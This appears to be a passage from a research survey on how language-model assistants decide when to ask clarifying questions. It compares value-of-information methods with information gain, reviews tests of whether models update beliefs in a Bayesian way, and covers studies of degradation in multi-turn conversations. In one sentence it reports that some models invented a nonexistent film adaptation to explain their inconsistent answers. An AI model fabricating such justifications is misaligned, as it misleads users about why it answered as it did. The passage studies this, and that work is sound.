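If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent.

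The team also built REIGN, a variant of REVOIR that replaces the quality of the answer with the logarithm of the true intent's probability under the belief. The expected reward is then the negative entropy of the belief, so the value of a question becomes its expected information gain. Information gain is therefore the VoI for an asker whose only goal is an accurate belief. REIGN and REVOIR use the same belief, candidate questions and cost function, so comparing them directly tests the choice of measure.

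#### Ambiguous questions

The first task used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 factual questions, each with several possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the first answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it up to five times. The cost function did not penalize messages within a word budget, which in the main runs was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A short question therefore carried no penalty, and its value to REVOIR depended on whether the simulated replies led to better answers.

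The comparison methods included answering directly and ReAct, in which the model writes a line of reasoning before it asks or answers. Another method used REVOIR's belief but kept asking until the entropy fell below a threshold. These are the results with the small model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
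| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

The scores differ little. Even a version that was given the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619. Without that help, the highest score when the first answer was final was 0.564. It came from sampling ReAct twenty times and choosing an answer by vote, but this took more than three times as many tokens as the setting where REVOIR used the most tokens.

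The methods differ more in how many questions they ask than in their scores. With the largest word budget and no corrections, REIGN asked 9.06 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.57 and scored 0.553. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This pattern fits the theory, since an asker that follows information gain keeps asking while it can still reduce its uncertainty, even if the answer has stopped improving.

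When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while the other interactive methods in the table asked more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections), which is true at the larger word budgets. At the smallest budget, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. The team ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

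With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers written with some reasoning scored higher than all the interactive methods. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, Gemini listed the actors from several versions. Covering several meanings at once is a real alternative to asking, but it gives the user more to read. The scoring did not penalise long answers, and an experiment that ignores reading time will undervalue questions.

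#### Cooking to a user's taste

The second task, ADAPT, asks an assistant to prepare meals in a simulated home with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the comparison methods could ask along the way. These are the results for users whose preferences were in neither the training data nor the examples:

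| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Assistant that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR nearly matched the method that always asks, with a tenth as many questions. This result depended at least as much on how REVOIR represented its belief as on the calculation of VoI. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead kept a belief over complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it satisfied only 33.0% to 36.4% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. This task had no information-gain variant, so the direct evidence for VoI over information gain comes from the first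 task.

Both tasks used simulated users. REVOIR predicted their replies with a different model or prompt from the one that played the user. In the first task, it kept most of its advantage when a fifth of the replies were dismissive, such as "Just go with your best guess." Nine people reviewed logged conversations from that task. They agreed with the simulated user about whether the last answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, the answer looked fine to the reviewers but conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that a simulated user corrects, which would make it riskier to act first and rely on corrections.

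### How people decide

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Act or Clarify?* whether people weigh uncertainty against cost. In their first experiment, 125 participants answered questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu had four or eight items, and the customer was either almost certain to prefer one kind or equally likely to want either.

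With the long menu, participants asked more often when they did not know the customer's preference. With the short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they more often listed every drink instead. Entropy alone would not predict this, because participants knew equally little about the customer in both cases. The difference was that the short menu had only four drinks, so listing them all took little effort.

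The researchers explain the pattern with expected regret, which is how much the best available action is expected to lose compared with acting on full knowledge. It equals the value of the clairvoyant's information. Let ε be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink and δ the penalty for listing everything. A partial list is worth 1 if it fits and 0 if it does not, so the expected regret is the smaller of ε and δ. With the values that best fit the participants' choices, not knowing the preference raises expected regret from 0.17 to 0.32 for the long menu but leaves it at 0.11 for the short one. A model based on expected regret fitted the choices better than versions that ignored the penalty or uncertainty, though it did not capture a tendency to choose the kind of drink mentioned last.

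The second experiment dealt with instructions that could be carried out in one, two or three ways, such as a friend's request to get a pot from a cabinet. A mistake could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to take each action from 0 to 100. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points between one option and two, but did not rise further with three. More serious mistakes raised them by about 4.5 points.

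These results only partly support the theory. People asked more when mistakes were serious, but the effect was small. VoI also implies that uncertainty should matter more when mistakes are serious. Going from one option to two raised the ratings by 21.2 points with serious mistakes and 18.6 with trivial ones, but the margins of error overlap widely. The experiment may understate the effect because participants rated imagined scenarios, where a broken door had no real consequences for them. Tsvilodub and colleagues also did not vary how burdensome it was to ask.

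### How language models decide

Studies of language models have mostly tested whether they ask more questions when they are uncertain. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 1,832 factual questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. Without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. The paper then tested a method called belief-augmented generation, in which the model writes ten answers to the same question, sees all ten, and decides whether to answer, ask or decline.

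With this method, Qwen3-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered directly when their ten answers agreed, and asked or declined more often as the answers diverged. This pattern did not appear when the prompt described the three options without showing the ten answers. But answers can diverge because the model does not know the facts, as well as because the question is ambiguous. Averaged over three versions of the prompt, 55% to 64% of the questions on which each model asked for clarification were ambiguous, about the same share as in the whole set. Some models invented an ambiguity, such as a film adaptation that does not exist, to explain their inconsistent answers. So these models asked more often when they were uncertain, but they did not reliably identify when the user could resolve the uncertainty.

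*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the missing information is easier to identify. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, and is told to pick the right grid or, if uncertain, ask. GPT-5-mini asked about 6% of the easy items and 17% of the medium and hard ones. When it could not ask, its accuracy on the items it had asked about was 71%, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about a quarter of both the easy and the hard items, and the smaller 7B version almost never asked.

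A person then answered the 116 questions that the larger Qwen model had asked. 42% of the questions were relevant to the task; for the rest, the person gave a clearer description of the grid instead of an answer. Accuracy on these items still fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. The difference is four items and may be due to chance, but from Good's theorem we would expect accuracy to improve if the model used the replies well.

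Neither study varied how serious a mistake would be, so a model's questions could track entropy perfectly in both without taking the consequences of being wrong into account.

### What VoI predicts about asking

If an assistant weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking, changing the consequences should change its behaviour even when its belief stays the same. It should ask more before sending an email than before showing a draft, because the user can still fix the draft. It should ask less when the user is in a hurry. It should never ask a question whose answer could not affect anything it does, now or later, however uncertain that answer is.

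For models that were not calculating VoI, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied only one of these factors, the chance of correction, and the results were mixed. When users could correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking under ReAct, as the theory predicts, while Llama-3.1-8B asked more. But the prompt for this condition stated that the model could commit to an answer sooner and use the feedback, so Claude may have been following that advice rather than weighing whether a question was worth asking. In a better test, the prompt would state only whether the user can make changes later.

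Tests of stakes have a similar problem, because a warning that mistakes are serious might make a model more cautious about everything, so that it asks more questions without choosing them any better. To check for this, an experimenter can raise the stakes of one detail and see whether the model shifts its questions to that detail. Suppose the poster is now for a company that will reject it if the font is wrong, and the four fonts are still equally likely. The loss from a wrong font rises from 0.04 to 1, and the VoI of the font question rises from 0.03 to 0.75. An assistant that considers consequences should switch its first question from language to font. One that follows information gain would ask about the font first in both cases, and one that had only become more cautious would have no reason to change the order of its questions.

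## Whether a language model holds a belief that answers update

Information gain and the value of information both depend on a belief. Ling and colleagues keep this belief outside the language model, where an ordinary program can update it by Bayes' rule. Researchers who test whether a model itself holds such a belief usually infer it from the model's text or from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and their methods measure different things.

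### Ways of reading a belief

In Intent-Sim, a 2023 method from Zhang and Choi, the model writes one clarifying question and then samples ten answers the user might give. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the ten becomes its probability. In one translation example, "There, on the trunk", the model asked what type of trunk the user meant. It described the back of a car in 60% of its answers and a storage chest in 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits.

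An older method, semantic entropy, groups answers to the request itself. Those answers may vary because the model doesn't know the facts, whereas Intent-Sim's simulated replies vary only in what the user might have meant. But Intent-Sim measures only the uncertainty that its one question addresses. If the model asks about the kind of ticket, Intent-Sim doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about the time of day. With only ten samples, it will also miss an intent that has a probability of 5% about 60% of the time. In Zhang and Choi's tests, Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63 at identifying the requests where clarification would help.

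A model may also make the same guess every time when the request doesn't justify it. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, therefore collect one answer from each of five different models and calculate the entropy across groups of similar answers. They count a request as unclear if even one of the five models gives a different answer. Here are the shares of requests that this method and repeated sampling from a single model marked as unclear:

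| Test set | Requests that need clarification | One model, sampled repeatedly | Five models, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

On IN3, a collection of vague task instructions, the single model must have missed at least three-fifths of the requests that needed clarification. Five models together identify more, but their disagreement is not the belief of any one of them. Disagreement also does not always mean that information is missing. Yang and colleagues had another model judge directly whether each request was complete, and its judgment differed from the entropy measure on 28% to 52% of requests, depending on the data set.

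Experimenters with access to a model's token probabilities can instead ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability of each option's letter. This gives a full distribution over the listed intents, but because the experimenter supplied the list, it does not show whether the model would have considered those intents unprompted. Oh and colleagues add that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities.

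Any language model can be asked to state its confidence, but no theory guarantees that the number matches the model's behaviour. The number usually refers to one answer. A model could state 90% confidence that it has listed Friday's flights correctly and have no information about which flight the user wants.

### Intent first or answer first

A belief should give consistent results however an experimenter measures it. One test is to have the model generate an intent and then the answer a user with that intent would give, and then to have it generate the answer first and the intent second. Under Bayes' rule, each pair of intent and answer has the same probability in either order.

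Suppose an assistant has every detail it needs to book a flight except whether the user wants the cheapest ticket or a direct flight, and it could ask whether the trip is for work. When it generates the user's intent first, it picks "direct" 20% of the time. It then answers "yes" to the work question 75% of the time after "direct" and 25% of the time after "cheapest". When it generates the answer first, it picks "yes" 50% of the time, then "direct" 60% of the time after "yes" and 10% of the time after "no".

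| | Intent first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, for work | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cheapest, not for work | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Direct, for work | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Direct, not for work | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total probability of "direct" | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Information gain of the question | 0.12 bits | 0.21 bits |

These made-up figures could not come from a single belief. The mismatch matters in practice because a system that took its starting belief from the left column and its updated beliefs from the right column would calculate a gain of only 0.002 bits and would probably never ask the question.

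Choudhury and colleagues point out that language models generally fail this test. The model computes each probability from a different prompt, so the results need not agree. This failure is one reason their system does not rely solely on the model's own updating after each answer. A model that fails the test does not derive both sets of figures from one exact belief, though it might still hold an approximate one.

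### The martingale test

The example also fails a simpler check, because the updated probabilities of "direct", 60% and 10%, average 35%, but the model started at 20%. Good's proof relied on the average being equal to the starting probability, as it is under Bayes' rule. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) built a test on this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They illustrate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for other missing patients and then make the prediction. The invented results contain no new data, so they should not change the prediction on average. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

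p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

where z₁ to zₙ are the results so far. If the average prediction shifts, the model has talked itself into something, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

They ran three experiments with artificial data whose true source was known, and reported violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, the property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

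This result applies only partly to conversation. The test assumes that the order of the data carries no information, as with patients in a trial, but in a conversation the reply "evening" means something different after a question about flights than after one about dinner. Most conversations also contain only a few answers, and the drift appeared over longer runs. The requirement that belief not shift on average still applies to systems that plan by simulating the user's replies. If generating those replies shifts the model's belief on average, the system will misjudge how useful its questions are.

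Later studies give more support to approximate Bayesian updating. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which models came close to the exact Bayesian prediction after seeing enough flips of a biased coin. The remaining error came from the models' starting beliefs rather than from how they updated. Another 2025 study, by Imran and colleagues, found partial coherence that improved with model size.

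### BayesBench

Samanta and colleagues tested belief updating over many turns in seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's beliefs by the probabilities it assigned to the letters of multiple-choice options, and rotated the options to cancel out any preference for a position. The models did not choose the questions, so the experiments test updating separately from asking.

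In the simplest task, a model saw 100 coin flips one at a time and predicted the next flip after each. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the next flip is heads after t flips is (1 + number of heads) / (2 + t), or 0.7 after six heads in eight flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1.

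The second task is closer to learning what a user wants. The team gave the model descriptions of four types of film viewer, followed by 50 ratings from one viewer. The model had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The team replaced film titles with neutral labels so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the films. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

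| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The models that best identified the viewer tended to give rating distributions furthest from the correct one. Some difference was unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings and the models received only averages. But this was true for all seven models, so it does not explain why the larger ones did worse on ratings. The larger models may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with the coin.

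Several models predicted ratings better when prompted to assume the viewer type they had judged most likely, though the gains were modest and uneven. These models had evidently inferred something about the viewer that they did not fully use until it was in the prompt. This is some evidence against the idea that a belief guides the model's replies, but it is also a reason to build systems that write the belief down.

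A medical task gave a similar result. Each simulated patient described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80. Yet errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat from turn to turn. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misjudged 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases, often by calling them emergencies.

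Taking part in the conversation also affected the models' beliefs. Five of the seven gave the correct urgency level a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after talking with an accurate patient than after reading the same facts. The two largest models showed no clear effect. The simulator had reworded the facts for the conversation, which may explain part of the difference between talking and reading. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

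### Confidence over a conversation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, measured how a model's confidence changes as it receives clues. They had one model give clues about a secret object or city while another guessed. They kept only the conversations that ended with a correct guess and no other plausible answer, then replayed them to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had to guess after every clue.

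The team compared several measures of confidence. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its guess being correct. P(Sufficient), which the team proposed, is the probability it assigns to the clues being enough to show that its guess is the only correct answer. P(Sufficient) is closer to a belief about intent, because a lucky guess can be right while many other answers remain possible.

To check whether confidence tracked information or just the length of the conversation, they sometimes replaced the latest clue with a useless exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "Yes". The results for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game were:

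| Measure | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Upward trend over turns (maximum 100) | Change after a useless exchange | Change after a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 | 16.9 | +2.4 | +12.5 |
| Agreement among sampled guesses | 56.9 | 2.6 | +0.8 | +19.9 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | +7.0 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 81.5 | −11.3 | +13.3 |

P(Sufficient) came closest to the model's accuracy and rose most steadily. It fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after a useless exchange, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it follows evidence, but an exchange with no information should leave a belief unchanged. With Qwen2.5-72B in the same game, P(Sufficient) fell about as much after a useless exchange (about 12 points) as after a real clue (13 points).

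The format also mattered. Summarising the clues in a single message changed accuracy by less than one point on average, but in the object game it lowered P(Sufficient) for Llama 3.1 70B from 34.8% to 15.3%. If the summary preserved the clues, a belief that depended only on the evidence would not have changed.

#### Twenty turns of detective work

In *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that what they call calibration error fell from above 0.5 and settled at around 0.2 within about ten turns. Models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen2.5 had up to 20 turns to question a simulated witness about a crime or to solve a puzzle with yes-or-no questions. The team sampled eight answers at each turn and averaged the results over 100 problems. Qwen2.5-7B's error came close to zero by turn 15, while another Qwen model's levelled off at about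 0.23.

The fall in calibration error may show only that the models found more of the right answers as they received more information. Calibration usually means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues instead define calibration error as the distance between the model's distribution over answers and the true one. If a case has only one culprit, the true distribution puts all its probability on that person, so the distance depends only on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that gave its answers 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but would still have a large error by this measure.

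The study also uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in unusual ways. Aleatoric uncertainty normally means randomness that no knowledge of the process could remove, and epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Li and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the probability that the model gives to wrong answers and "epistemic" for the entropy of all its answers. By their definitions, a model that always named the same innocent suspect would have the highest possible aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though its error would come from missing knowledge.

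The plotted values are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. If each case has one right answer, calibration error cannot exceed the probability given to wrong answers. In the plots, that probability stays below 0.2 even when calibration error is above 0.5, so the team must have calculated at least one of the two differently from its definition.

Li and colleagues also prove that, without interaction, calibration error has a lower limit that depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. A user's answer does not change the training data, so this theorem does not explain why the error fell during the conversations.

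#### Falling uncertainty in failed conversations

A model can become more certain during a conversation without getting closer to what the user wants. Oh and colleagues also tracked uncertainty during their simulated customer-service conversations, which came from the τ²-bench benchmark. Uncertainty fell in both failed and successful conversations. In the telecom tasks, it fell more sharply near the end of failed conversations than near the end of successful ones.

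Under the probabilistic account, an asker can become certain of the wrong intent if its list of intents leaves out the true one. But a simpler explanation is possible. These measures come from the model's own words, and the last messages of a service call may be predictable whether or not the problem has been solved.

In the same study, Oh and colleagues found a weakness in how models predict answers. The assistant's model assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than the model that played the customer did. Choosing a question and updating a belief on the answer both depend on such predictions.

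### When an instruction arrives in pieces

The strongest apparent evidence against a working belief comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the other facts in later turns. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

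The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | How the model receives the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concat | All the pieces in one message, as a list |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per turn |
| Recap | As in Sharded, with a last turn that repeats all the pieces |
| Snowball | One new piece per turn, together with all the earlier ones |

Concat controls for any meaning lost in the splitting. If any had been lost, models would also do badly when given all the pieces in one list. A model that succeeds with Full and Concat but fails with Sharded has trouble when the pieces arrive gradually.

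Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% when the whole instruction came at once and 65% when it came in pieces. They also report an average drop of 39% across the six tasks, which they must have calculated differently, since a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%. Performance fell for every model, even in conversations of only two turns. They attribute little of the drop to lost ability, measured by each model's best runs, and most of it to a wider gap between the best and worst runs of the same task.

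In the experiments, models filled in missing details with assumptions, offered complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them. The set-up gave the models no hint that information was missing. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose which piece of information to reveal next based on the conversation, and kept revealing pieces whether or not the model asked. In manual checks, simulation errors disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

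#### Which version of the account this contradicts

Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or bit by bit, because it multiplies the same probabilities in both cases. An ideal asker would therefore do as well with information spread over several turns as with the same information given all at once. Language models do worse when the information is spread out, which is evidence against the view that they hold a belief and update it correctly.

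These models fail to meet the standard, but that is not evidence against it. The standard helps identify the mistake, which is that the model treats its own guess as if it were information about the user.

A real user who sees a wrong answer will often object, so the lack of an objection is some evidence that the answer was right. The simulated user only moved on to the next piece. Treating this as approval would be reasonable for a model in ordinary conversation, but wrong in the experiment.

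The scores also measure what the models wrote, and a model might register every new fact but still answer by editing an old draft. The film-rating results in BayesBench suggest that a model can fail to use what it has inferred. The drop is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a belief guides the model's replies than against the claim that the model has a belief at all.

If an early guess makes the model's later answers worse, as the drop suggests, designers should count that as a loss when calculating the value of information. A wrong early answer carried no penalty in this experiment, because the conversation continued, so a calculation that left out this loss would show little harm in answering at once.

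#### The model's own earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, blame most of the failures on the model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning, which they call contextual inertia. They selected conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model solved the same problem more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once. They then used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each error. It attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies, which were either wrong or misleading in light of what came later, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

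Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so whether the conversation ended well or badly. A model that updated properly would keep its reasoning unless new facts conflicted with it. The same problem arises when the user first gives wrong figures and corrects them later. Asking more questions at the start would not help in that case, because the user appears to have given complete information.

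A classification by GPT-4o is only an interpretation of what went wrong. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's earlier replies directly. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply raised the score by 0.068, and using the word once raised it by 0.069, so the gain did not come from making the conversation shorter.

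The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. Among tasks scored as simply right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where an earlier draft may contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies.

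Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt performance. Most replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these gains could come from a second attempt at the answer, so the team compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The reruns with one edited reply still did better by 0.085 on average.

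These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' figure of 70% to 90%, which covers only failures. Earlier replies often cause failures, but across all conversations they help nearly as much as they harm. The average gain from deleting all earlier replies is 0.027, about a seventh of the average drop that Li and colleagues measured, so most of the drop remains.

The guessing games that Zhang and colleagues used showed almost no drop. The researchers suggest that this is because the games require no complicated reasoning. The replayed conversations also differed in that they included the questions and clues but not the model's earlier guesses, so the model had no earlier answer to stick to.

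#### Newer models

Li and colleagues tested 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task that Laban and colleagues used. Splitting the instructions lowered the average score, on a 0-to-1 scale, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so doing well with complete instructions does not guarantee that a model will do well when the details arrive later.

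## Algorithms that compute information gain during the conversation

Engineers can use information gain to choose questions without changing the language model's weights. A program prompts the model to list possible user intents and possible questions, calculates which question should most reduce uncertainty about the intent, and sends that question to the user.

### From a fixed list to sampled intents

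Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis presented an early example in 2023. As Choudhury and colleagues describe it, their program starts with a complete list of items the user might want. For each item, a language model judges whether the answer to each candidate question would be yes or no. The program asks the question that should leave the least entropy, then removes the items that don't fit the reply.

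Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, extended this approach to several turns. For each possible question, their program divides the remaining possibilities into those that would produce a "yes" and those that would produce a "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for each group, building a tree up to three steps deep. It scores a question by the information gained along its branches, weighting each branch by its probability. They tested the method on 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and on simplified medical diagnosis and technical support. The method raised success rates by an average of 38.1% relative to plain prompting, in which the model writes its next message without this search.

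In one of the medical tests, which had five diseases, giving GPT-4 the list of possibilities improved its success rate far more than changing the method did, though ordinary requests seldom come with such a list. With plain prompting, GPT-4 succeeded in 44.2% of cases without the list and 91.3% with it. Uncertainty of Thoughts raised these figures to 49.1% and 97.0%.

Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model write the list of possible answers itself. In their version of 20 Questions, which allowed ten questions to identify an animal, the model named 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five questions. The program then asked the question that divided the animals most evenly. This worked better than having the model write one question directly or choose among the five it had proposed. Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities did significantly worse than treating them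 as equally likely, which suggests that those probabilities were a poor starting belief. The advantage over letting the model decide what to ask was much smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

These three methods assume that an intent determines the answer to every question. Information gain then equals the entropy of the answer, and the best yes-or-no question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely. The assumption holds in a second test by Kobalczyk and colleagues, where the unknown is a computer program and each question is an input to run it on, because a given program returns a fixed output. It fails for patients because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, not having a fever does not completely rule out COVID-19. If four in five people with some illness have a fever, a "no" should multiply the probability of that illness by 0.2 before rescaling,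 but a method that makes this assumption rules the illness out.

### One turn of BED-LLM

Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM to estimate information gain without that assumption. Suppose it is playing 20 Questions about famous people and has learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The next turn has five steps:

1. **Sample hypotheses.** The model writes a varied list of people who might fit, with a target of at least 15. It writes them as one list because separate requests produce too little variety. When the researchers sampled one name at a time, 200 times, a few prominent figures such as Vincent van Gogh dominated the results.
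2. **Discard contradictions.** The model checks each person against every earlier answer, and BED-LLM removes anyone for whom the recorded answer has a probability below 0.2. The remaining people get equal weight. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but it still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks until the filter removed them.
3. **Propose questions.** The model sees the conversation and the list, and writes 15 questions meant to divide the list into balanced groups.
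4. **Estimate the gain.** For each person and question, the program reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer. From these it calculates the entropy of the answer, minus the average entropy that remains when the model knows who the person is.
5. **Ask and update.** BED-LLM asks the question with the highest gain, records the reply and starts again, keeping the people who are still consistent. If only one person remains, it guesses.

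Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with made-up figures:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once the person is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

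The answer to "Born in Antarctica?" would be "no" for everyone on the list, and an earlier reply already settled the question about the 19th century. "European?" divides the list almost evenly, and the model is nearly sure of the answer for each person. An expected entropy of 0.17 bits corresponds to being 97.5% sure every time.

A rule that considered only the entropy of the answer would also select "European?" here. If that question were missing from the candidates, the rule would select the question about metal, which provides almost no information, while BED-LLM would select the question of whether the person is an artist.

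BED-LLM's update is cruder than the calculation that selects the question. If a reply had a probability of 0.95 for one person and 0.25 for another, Bayes' rule would favour the first by almost four to one, but BED-LLM keeps both at equal weight. Below the threshold of 0.2, it treats an unlikely answer as impossible. If a user makes a mistake about something the model considers certain, BED-LLM deletes the true intent, and the same check removes it again whenever the model proposes it later.

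### Which parts of the method matter

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They gave the questioner only the category. Another copy of the same model answered, with access to the target but not to the rest of the conversation. They also tested versions of BED-LLM, each with one part changed. The last column below is the unweighted average over the 18 combinations of model and category.

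| Method | What differs from the full method | GPT-4o, animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
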